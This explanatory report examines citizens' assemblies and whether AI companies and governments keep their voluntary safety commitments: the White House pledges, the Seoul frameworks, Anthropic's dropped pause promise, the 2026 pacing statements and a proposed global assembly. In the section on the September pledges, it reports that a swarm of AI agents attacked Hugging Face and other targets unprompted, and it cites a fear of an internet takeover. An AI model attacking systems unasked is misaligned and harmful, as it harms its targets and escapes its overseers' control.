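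To reach these figures, the researchers compared each recommendation with policy documents from before and after the assembly. They also interviewed or surveyed 76 people with inside knowledge, including the officials who had drafted the policies. They had approached more than 450. When a policy changed in line with a recommendation but nothing else linked the two, they usually recorded no impact, so they may have missed some influence. They also left 62 recommendations unclassified because the evidence was weak or contradictory. Even if all 62 had made a difference, the total would be only 23%.

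Good design wasn't enough to make the other assemblies influential. Scotland's was procedurally advanced, yet Einhauser, who examined it in detail as part of Pfeffer's team, found no effect on policy decisions. She attributes this partly to the uneven quality of the recommendations, but mainly to weak support from the body that commissioned the assembly. Some people in the Scottish government felt that parliament had imposed it on them. Pfeffer concludes that the most important factor was whether political leaders handed over real authority and backed the process.

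Gdańsk, in Poland, is a less clear counterexample than it first seems. The mayor promised to treat the recommendations of the city's 2016–17 assemblies as binding, and the city carried out about 75% of them. Most of the rest were too general for anyone to tell whether they had been carried out. *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens’ Assemblies* reports that at least 11% of the recommendations came about for other reasons, such as a national law or pressure from interest groups, and that the city had planned or even started some before the assemblies met. One person involved said officials had used an assembly to gain "social legitimacy" for ideas already on the way. Nobody monitored what happened to the recommendations afterwards.

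The best-known figures on uptake come from the OECD, which had data for 55 of the 289 processes in its collection. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those 55, all of them in 36% and none in 11%. Depending on what happened in the other 234, the share of all processes in which authorities carried out more than half could be anywhere from about 15% to over 95%. The figures also don't separate recommendations that changed a policy from those that matched one.

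The OECD's individual success stories also need careful reading. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė credit a 2014 citizens' jury on road safety in South Australia with helping to cut deaths and serious injuries by 28%. But they measure the fall from a peak in 2012, two years before the jury met, and the numbers would probably have fallen after an unusually bad year anyway.

*Does the Formulation of Citizens' Assemblies' Proposals Matter for Their Implementation?*, a study of four local climate assemblies in Poland, should help explain why some recommendations do better than others. Szymaniak-Arnesen compares the wording of 210 recommendations from 2021 and 2023 with the authorities' reports on what they did about them, and also interviews local policymakers. One aim is to learn whether some wordings make it easier for officials to leave a recommendation out or declare that existing practice already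 fulfils it. The interviews are important because an authority's own report may reveal little, as Berlin's example shows.

### How to hold a government to its promise

Organisers have tried several ways to make it harder for an authority to ignore an assembly.

| Method | Example | What the authority has to do | How it can still avoid change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised reply | Berlin | Adopt each recommendation or explain why not | Present existing policy as its response |
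| Promise to comply | Gdańsk | Carry out the recommendations | Ask about things it has already decided |
| Referendum | Ireland | Let voters decide | Never call the vote |
| Joint drafting | Paris | Consider a bill that citizens helped to write | Amend the bill or vote it down |
| Standing assembly | East Belgium | Answer recommendations on topics that citizens chose | Reject them and give reasons |

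A promise to reply is the easiest commitment for an authority to make, and the easiest to meet with words alone. The reply would be more useful if the authority had to publish a list of what it already planned to do on the subject before the assembly met. Anyone could then compare the reply with the list to see what was new, and members wouldn't waste a weekend recommending something that was already about to happen.

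Polish cities make a stronger promise. According to Szymaniak-Arnesen, people in Poland commonly understand an assembly's recommendations to bind the authority politically, though not legally. An authority that makes such a promise could require 80% of members to support a recommendation, so that it wouldn't have to act on a narrow majority. Under that rule, the French convention's proposed speed limit would have failed in the assembly, and Macron wouldn't have had to reject it.

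Once politicians call a referendum, the decision is no longer theirs, and the result has a legitimacy that an assembly of 99 people can't provide. But a referendum works best when the assembly can turn its work into one clear question, so it would be poorly suited to a hundred technical rules for AI developers.

Paris has a standing assembly of 100 residents, who can write a bill together with councillors and city staff. In 2024 the city council adopted one on homelessness. Writing a bill together lets the councillors who will vote on it and the staff who will carry it out raise objections while the text can still change. But they can also steer members away from anything difficult, and an outsider who reads the final text can't easily tell which happened.

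Most assemblies dissolve after they report, so no one is left to object when the authority does nothing. East Belgium, Belgium's small German-speaking region, has a permanent council instead. *Catching the deliberative wave (2020)* describes it as 24 randomly selected citizens who influence the political agenda. They choose topics for separate assemblies, so the government can't limit citizens to questions it finds convenient. They also follow up the results with the regional parliament, which has to respond.

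The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* counts 41 deliberative processes with a permanent place in government in 2023, up from 22 in 2020. But 13 of the 19 permanent cases in the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* were local, whereas the rules that matter most to AI developers are usually national or international.

Some researchers want to give assemblies some legal power, such as the right to delay a law or force a vote on a proposal. The obvious objection is that voters don't elect the members and can't remove them. Pfeffer cites survey research in which most people didn't want assemblies to have the only say. A right to force a vote seems easier to defend than a veto, because elected politicians would still make the decision but would have to do so in public.

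None of these methods binds a company directly. A company has to follow an assembly's recommendation only after a government makes it law. Even then, the company may be able to move the work to another country, which is one argument for a global assembly.

### The first assemblies on AI

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 names by a weighted lottery. People on the political right made up 11% of those who answered, but only 7% of the 177 and 8% of the final group.

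Members identified eight groups of issues and narrowed them to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of AI output, and responsible practices. They then wrote proposals on each, 20 by the organisers' count, some for society and some for policymakers. They wanted a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for works made by people, and an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance.

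The group settled some choices by vote and approved the final wording, but the published report gives no vote counts. Without them, a politician can't tell whether nearly everyone wanted the levy or it barely passed. A few of the proposals are specific enough to check, such as creating a Swiss federal AI office, but developing AI in line with "Swiss values" is too vague.

The organisers had an interest in one of the recommendations. EPFL's AI centre hosted and partly funded the assembly, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk. The members then called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. They may well have reached this view independently, since 57% of people in the earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, and members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But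 the recommendation would have been more convincing if the host had no stake in research funding.

No government commissioned the assembly, and the report mentions no promise of an official reply. Two members of the national parliament spoke to the group on the first day, so at least some politicians know about it. By early December 2026, the federal government did not appear to have answered the proposals.

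Snohomish County, north of Seattle, came closer to the usual model. Local journalists had reported that some governments in Washington State were using AI without clear policies, and Sanford (2026), in *Cascade PBS reporting prompts “Civic Assembly” in Snohomish County*, says this partly prompted the assembly. Its remit was how the county government itself should use AI. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, 40 residents began work on the weekend of 2 May 2026. Sanford and other local reporters put the number at 29. Some members may have dropped out, which would matter because a balanced group can become unbalanced if more than a quarter of its members leave.

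New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that members considered more than 50 proposals over three weekends and approved 35 "with strong consensus". Their recommendations covered transparency, accountability, privacy, human oversight and the environment. New America puts the members' total work at more than 1,000 hours, an average of more than 25 hours for each of 40 people.

The county council has been friendly but hasn't committed to adopting the recommendations. Council members said they would take them seriously and consider adopting them into law, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Richmond's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (2026) reports that the council formally recognised the assembly's work in July. By early December, there was no public sign that it had passed any of the 35 recommendations.

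It is too early to call this a failure after five months, since Melbourne's council took seven to reply. The county also has an advantage over a national government, because it can decide how its own staff use AI without asking anyone else. If the council requires a person to review certain AI decisions, it loses nothing to counties that don't. The assembly will therefore be a fair test of whether citizens can influence a willing local authority, but it won't show whether they can restrain a government or company in an AI race.

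A national assembly would come closer to that test. An Irish parliamentary committee has called for one on AI. Ireland has more experience than most countries of acting on assemblies' recommendations, but several large technology companies have their European headquarters there. Irish politicians would therefore have to weigh the citizens' advice against the interests of companies that are major employers and taxpayers, which they didn't have to do over abortion.

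### What to ask citizens and what to leave to experts

Some questions don't suit an assembly, however much power it has. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a checklist that advises against public deliberation when an issue is solely technical, when it needs an immediate response, or when the authority has already chosen a solution. Deliberation is more useful when no option is clearly right and when several groups will have to act on the choice.

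If a hospital's AI system started to recommend dangerous doses, engineers would have to find out within hours whether the cause was a faulty update, bad data or an attacker. A citizens' assembly would be no use for this. About half of the processes for which the OECD had data on preparation needed at least 12 weeks before participants met. Members would also have to rely on the engineers to explain the logs, so their verdict would add little to that explanation.

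Citizens could do valuable work before the accident by deciding when a hospital must tell patients that AI helped choose their treatment, how many errors are too many, and who has the authority to switch the system off. The last two decisions involve a trade-off, because patients may also suffer if a useful system goes offline. Doctors and engineers can estimate the harm on each side, but their training gives them no special right to decide how much of one harm to accept to avoid the other.

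The same division of labour could apply to the release of powerful AI models. Experts might estimate that a safety test catches nine out of ten dangerous models. Whether missing the tenth is acceptable is a question about values, and the people who would bear the risk have a good claim to answer it. An assembly could set the acceptable miss rate before a company has a finished model and a strong reason to argue for a higher rate.

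This works less well when experts disagree. If one group of experts thinks a model has a one in 100 chance of causing a disaster and another thinks it is one in a million, a limit of one in 10,000 doesn't settle whether the company may release it. Members could also decide what happens in such cases, for example that a company has to wait if two of three independent testers think the model exceeds the limit. This rule would be somewhat arbitrary but clear.

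Citizens can also return later to judge whether an authority or company kept to the limits. Dakota County, in the United States, did something similar with 24 residents who had advised it on a land-use plan. The county called them back to review how officials had interpreted their recommendations, and they voted on whether the plan reflected what they had meant. Citizens are better suited to this than to investigating an accident, because they know best what they intended.

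An AI assembly would need to meet again, since limits that made sense for one generation of models may not suit the next. A standing body like East Belgium's could review those limits every year. But to judge a company's conduct, the body's members would need to see test results and incident reports, which the company could withhold unless the law required it to share them.

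## Whether AI developers and states keep what they agree

AI companies have often promised to share safety information without a law requiring it, and some have promised to hold back models they can't make safe. These two promises require very different things of the companies.

### What a signature commits anyone to

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of text | Example | What would break it |
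|---|---|---|
| Statement of concern | "AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it" | Nothing |
| Pledge | "We will let outside experts test our models" | Refusing to let them |
| Conditional pledge | "We will pause for three months if our four largest rivals do" | Carrying on after all four have paused |
| Checked obligation | "Inspectors will test each model and fine us if we release one that fails" | Releasing a model that failed |

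A company can sign a statement of concern without changing what it does, though the statement may still be useful because rivals learn that they share a worry. If a company breaks a pledge, outsiders may never find out unless an auditor, a regulator or perhaps a citizens' assembly is monitoring it.

Conditional pledges suit a stag hunt, where a company will pause only if it strongly trusts its rivals, because no company has to pause first and hope the others follow. But if all five companies wait for the other four, they can race for years without any of them breaking its pledge, so they also need a common starting date.

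### Two meetings at Asilomar

Scientists have twice gone to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to agree on limits for a new technology. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Berg later wrote that scientists universally observed this moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar to decide how to end it.

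They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Scientists could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones would require sealed facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside, and scientists would put off the most dangerous. Some participants resisted any limits. One evening, lawyers explained that researchers might be liable if someone got hurt, which seems to have made a few participants more cooperative.

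The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of America's biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976. An institution that ignored them could lose its funding. In 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in two patients abroad without the required approval, and the NIH took away some of his grants. Officials relaxed the rules over the years as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

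The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, held a meeting on AI at Asilomar in January 2017. Participants discussed draft principles in small groups, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90% supported. One of the 23 principles they kept was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, were among the signers. But the text didn't define what counted as cutting corners, and nobody was responsible for checking whether developers did it.

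The biologists' agreement covered particular experiments, so a funding agency could turn it into rules. The 2017 principles were mostly about values, and the 90% requirement favoured wording that few people could object to. Even a more precise text would have needed someone to enforce it. Most of the biologists depended on public money, whereas the leading AI companies raise their own.

The biologists also had less to lose. Genentech, the first big company built on the new technique, opened in 1976, a year after the meeting. The NIH's rules didn't bind private companies, although many followed them voluntarily. The meeting is therefore good evidence that researchers can turn a shared worry into rules that last, but weak evidence that rivals who already have billions of dollars at stake can do the same.

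### How companies scored on their White House promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every answer. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

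| Company | Share of the 30 points earned |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% |

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights: they averaged 17%, and eleven earned no points. (The article also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

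A missing point means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. A company could also earn a point for something it would have done anyway. The first seven signers averaged 69.0% and the next eight averaged 44.6%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing.

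Vague wording made the promises easier to keep. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company's new model was exempt if it only matched the best models of that time. The White House set up no system to check what the companies did. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring signers to report after six months on what they have done and what they changed because of the commitment.

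### The deadline after Seoul

Sixteen companies made a much stronger promise at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the text. Each company promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

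This is close to an agreement to pause, and it included American, European and Chinese rivals. But each company chose its own limits, so one could stop while another with an equally dangerous model carried on, and both would have kept their word. That gives the companies little idea of what to expect from each other.

The companies were supposed to publish their limits before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found that four companies had published safety frameworks by September 2024. Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, judged that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). By late 2025, eight of the twenty signers,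 including all three Chinese companies, still hadn't published a framework.

Only 60% of the signers had published a document a year and a half after Seoul, though this was the easy part of what they had agreed to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve existing frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

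Some frameworks also contain escape clauses. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was being honest about competitive pressure, but rivals now know that its caution depends partly on theirs. If every company had such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their limits.

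*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how an outside reviewer could check these promises. The simplest method is to grade each commitment as written, but grades for vague commitments depend heavily on who gives them. Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can first turn each commitment into specific controls, as American companies do for their financial reporting. For example, "We restrict access to our models" might become a list of the people who have access, which a reviewer could compare with the computer logs every month. But even a strict reviewer can't do much about a weak commitment, and under the second method the company still helps decide what the reviewer checks.

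### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still expected to delay, mainly if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, and it promised regular public reports on risk.

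Anthropic's argument is sound for a company that expects at least one rival to race, because pausing alone is that company's worst outcome in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. But Anthropic could have made the same argument when it first made the promise. Dropping the promise also gave every other developer a reason to think a joint pause less likely.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the decision in calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the company's wider strategy of leading the field so that others copy its safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the strategy also pushes others to race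 towards superintelligence, and that the practices they copy aren't nearly good enough.

The Brussels researchers who built scenarios in 2025 were very unsure whether a leading company would pause when its own policy required it. Anthropic changed its policy before this could be tested.

### From a statement to a delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. Signers included Kaplan, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. None of them promised to slow down. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped "establish common knowledge" that companies might need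 a way to coordinate.

The companies' leaders went further in September, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon publicly resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing. Days after the resignation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside others, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

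In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety work.
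2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without waiting for anyone else. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, its evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. These terms make the promise easy to check.

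Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, records how other AI leaders responded to Amodei within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI's successor, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise on evaluators. Hassabis called Amodei's direction correct but said the details needed work. Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore made the same specific promise, while Musk and Hassabis had only expressed support. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know their proposal was a bid to shape regulation in their favour.

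Antitrust law may hinder the second step, because competitors who agree to slow their products risk violating it. Amodei wanted the American government to issue a narrow waiver for conversations about safety. Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting such individual exemptions in 2004. A scenario workshop where rivals work out a joint pause could itself create a legal problem for participants.

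On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord also covered oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump compared the accord to a constitution. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarised the companies' terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which could help enforce the promises if it had the power to see the auditors' findings and act on them.

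### What six weeks buys

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had started work at the company. He proposes laws that would require all frontier developers to accept outside evaluators and observe a longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

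The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because research continues during the delay. By January, Anthropic's researchers may have found better methods, so the delayed AI model would start from a better position.

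The waiting period looks more promising. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait for as long as AI was taking over AI research, the group expects that full automation of the research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it expects delays of about two months for the research and three and a half to five months for office work. The group generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. It also wants a much longer slowdown, and Lifland says the figures are highly uncertain.

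Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a company could lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when dangerous systems arrive. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives rivals little reason to think Anthropic had made a painful sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) replied that Anthropic was giving up more than six weeks, because it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

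The delay also shows how restraint differs from a commitment. Nine months after giving up its promise to pause alone, Anthropic slowed down alone, choosing when and for how long. Rivals could see that it was willing to do this once, but couldn't count on it doing so again. By 5 December, none of them appeared to have announced a matching delay in training.

Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how long a slowdown needs to be. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He would limit any slowdown among democracies to their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. If Lifland is right, American companies could keep every promise they made to each other and still not have enough time unless China slowed down too.

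### A declaration from outside the industry

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. It grew out of a closed meeting in New Orleans that January, where the Future of Life Institute brought together people from the left and right, trade unions and churches. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and Pause AI.

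This comes closer to Kahane's method than anything the companies did, because people who usually oppose each other met before they signed. They may have found it easier to agree because they were asking other people to change. No leading AI developer signed, and a teachers' union, for example, doesn't have to give up anything for a company to install an off switch.

The signers could still coordinate among themselves, for example by all backing the same bill and refusing to endorse politicians who voted against it. That would test their coordination, because a union might have to oppose a politician who supported it on wages. So far there is little public evidence that they have done this. Many of the organisations were already campaigning on AI, so evidence of coordination would have to show them doing something they hadn't planned before New Orleans.

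### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

The American and Chinese governments talked about AI at two summits in autumn 2026, but put little in writing. After the September meeting, the White House published a fact sheet, which Amodei cites, on steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encourage further cooperation. The American government also announced a regular dialogue on AI.

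In November, Trump said, without giving details, that he and President Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this in any written statement released after the talks.

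A hotline is useful because a government might otherwise mistake a runaway AI's cyberattack for a deliberate one. It is also relatively easy to agree on, since neither country has to slow down or let in inspectors. But it works only if officials are willing to admit that their own country's AI has caused harm.

### Where the agreements came from

| Agreement | What prompted it | Did the signers work through the problem together first? | What followed |
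|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Scientists' worries about their own experiments | Yes, at a conference | Rules tied to funding |
| AI principles, 2017 | General concern about AI | Yes, at a conference | Signatures, but no enforcement |
| White House, 2023 | Pressure from the government | No known exercise | Companies earned 53.3% of the points on average |
| Seoul, 2024 | A summit of governments | No known exercise | 12 of 20 companies published frameworks |
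| Company pledges, September 2026 | Faster progress, an incident and political pressure | No known exercise | Evaluators at Anthropic |
| Pro-Human Declaration, 2026 | Concern outside the industry | Yes, at a closed meeting | Signatures |
| US–China hotline, 2026 | A summit | No known exercise | A written announcement |

None of the company promises can be traced to a scenario exercise. The September pledges followed the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei urged every company to act as if the attack had been its own. Every company saw the same danger and knew that its rivals had seen it too, which is what organisers hope an exercise will achieve.

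The threat of legislation also mattered. The executives spoke 51 days before the midterm elections, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a law to force a pause.

Amodei puts more weight on competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates may name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression. This competition can spread practices that help with hiring, such as publishing safety research, but it is less likely to spread a long pause, because many recruits also want to work for the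 company with the best model.

Shared discussion may have contributed in less visible ways. Altman said pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks before he endorsed it, and the employees' statement had circulated since July. That could explain how rivals responded to a 3,800-word essay within hours. To find out, researchers would have to ask the executives what they had been willing to do in June, before the statement and the incident, and what they had expected their competitors to do.

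After an incident, companies are willing to sign something but have little time to write it well. The September pledges were specific about evaluators, for whom the companies had a model in the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The companies had no comparable model for how much to slow down or who would check. Participants in an exercise held before the next incident could draft those terms, with dates and a test that applies to every company, and get advice from antitrust lawyers on what rivals may discuss.

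## Proposals for a worldwide citizens' assembly on AI

Even if companies draft the terms of a slowdown well, each will want to know whether the others are complying. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, think an assembly of people chosen by lottery from around the world could help them find out. The assembly would have to earn the trust of governments that don't trust each other.

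### A race inside a race

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, start from the pledges that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made in September. They argue that the companies can't simply agree to slow down, because their race is part of a larger one between the United States and China. Each government fears that holding back would give the other a strategic advantage. American companies and officials use the threat from China as their main argument against binding rules at home. The companies would lose that excuse if the governments ended their race.

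Landemore and Tang think both races are stag hunts. The stag is AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing on alone. In their view, any rival that trusted the others would rather slow down with them than take a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including itself. If they are right, each rival only needs good reason to believe that the others are holding back, and no single authority has to force them to stop.

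Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of the verification. But the companies bring in these evaluators and set the risk limits they apply, so a competitor might doubt their verdict, and a rival government would have even more reason to. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

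A lottery would prevent either the US or the Chinese government from choosing the assembly's members. Each would distrust a panel of experts appointed by the other. A fair draw from the world's population favours neither, and few of the people drawn would have a career or a fortune that depended on who won the AI race.

### Does every player want the stag?

Landemore and Tang say that no hunter prefers the hare, but some players talk as if they do. According to Hendrix, President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins." Someone who means this literally would rather win than slow down together, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that China had stopped wouldn't persuade them to stop, because winning would then be easier.

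Landemore and Tang could reply that hunters talk this way once they no longer trust the others. In November, Trump agreed with President Xi that some "joint guardrails" were needed, which slightly supports their reading. Public statements can't settle the question, since a leader who wants a deal may still talk tough to get better terms. A mediator could learn more by asking each government in confidence.

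The American government has also changed the companies' incentives. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Trump warned AI companies not to slow down and said the government could use its "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against them. In the earlier example of six companies, a joint pause was worth 4 to each company and racing was worth 3. If the government imposed a penalty of 2 on any company that paused, the joint pause would be worth only 2, and a company would race even if it fully trusted its rivals to pause.

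The White House accord reduced this threat by approving regular meetings between companies to set safety standards. Austin thinks officials could still use antitrust law against any coordination they dislike, including a slowdown. The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, revealed that it was investigating several signers over possible harms to consumers.

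The companies don't all weigh the risks the same way either. Sam Altman, explaining how OpenAI's approach to safety differs from Anthropic's, said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. OpenAI might still prefer a joint pause to a race, but probably a shorter one, or one that starts at a higher level of danger.

A week before the essay with Landemore appeared, Tang seemed less confident that coordination could work without coercion. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) argued that ending the deadlock would take shared rules as well as each company's conscience, and gave the Montreal Protocol as a model. Shared rules can create assurance, but the protocol also relies on trade restrictions. If AI needs something similar, an assembly that acts only as a witness won't be enough.

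### What a hundred laypeople could verify

The assembly couldn't search a data centre for a hidden training run, so it would depend on what evaluators told it. If evaluators caught only half of all secret runs, even an assembly that everyone trusted would miss the other half. The assembly could still make the evaluators' reports more believable and set the risk limits that companies now set for themselves.

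Some rivals have verified agreements without a neutral witness. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases. A government that can send its own experts may not care what an assembly of a hundred laypeople thinks. But AI companies and states may be less willing to admit a rival's experts, because an inspector who sees how a company trains its models could copy its methods. They might accept neutral evaluators who reported to an assembly.

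The assembly would also have to decide what the companies should slow down. Tang told a Japanese broadcaster in September that what AI is doing has to be verifiable, but that this "doesn't mean everything needs to slow down", according to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026). Tang compared AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets, and said that safe tools such as translation should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for the least understood systems should go to safer uses. An assembly might agree quickly on these examples but struggle with the systems that fall between them.

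### Would Washington or Beijing listen?

A worldwide assembly, made up almost entirely of non-Americans, is unlikely to change the American administration's AI policy when majorities of American voters haven't. Austin cites polls in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". None of the six climate assemblies that Pfeffer's team studied made a government reverse its position, even though they all consisted of the government's own citizens.

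An assembly could do more for a leader who already wanted a deal. In Ireland, politicians who were afraid to act alone on abortion could point to the citizens' recommendation. An American president could tell critics that a slowdown was a global assembly's recommendation and not a concession to China. This would help only if those critics respected the assembly, and many American politicians would probably treat it as foreign interference. The Chinese government doesn't face competitive elections, so it needs less political cover, but it might value a verdict that made its restraint look responsible.

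Another option is to give the assembly power inside a company. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested adding a global assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the appointed members with one. Such an assembly could stop a release without waiting for a government. But OpenAI would have to agree to the arrangement, and its rivals would have little reason to pause just because OpenAI did.

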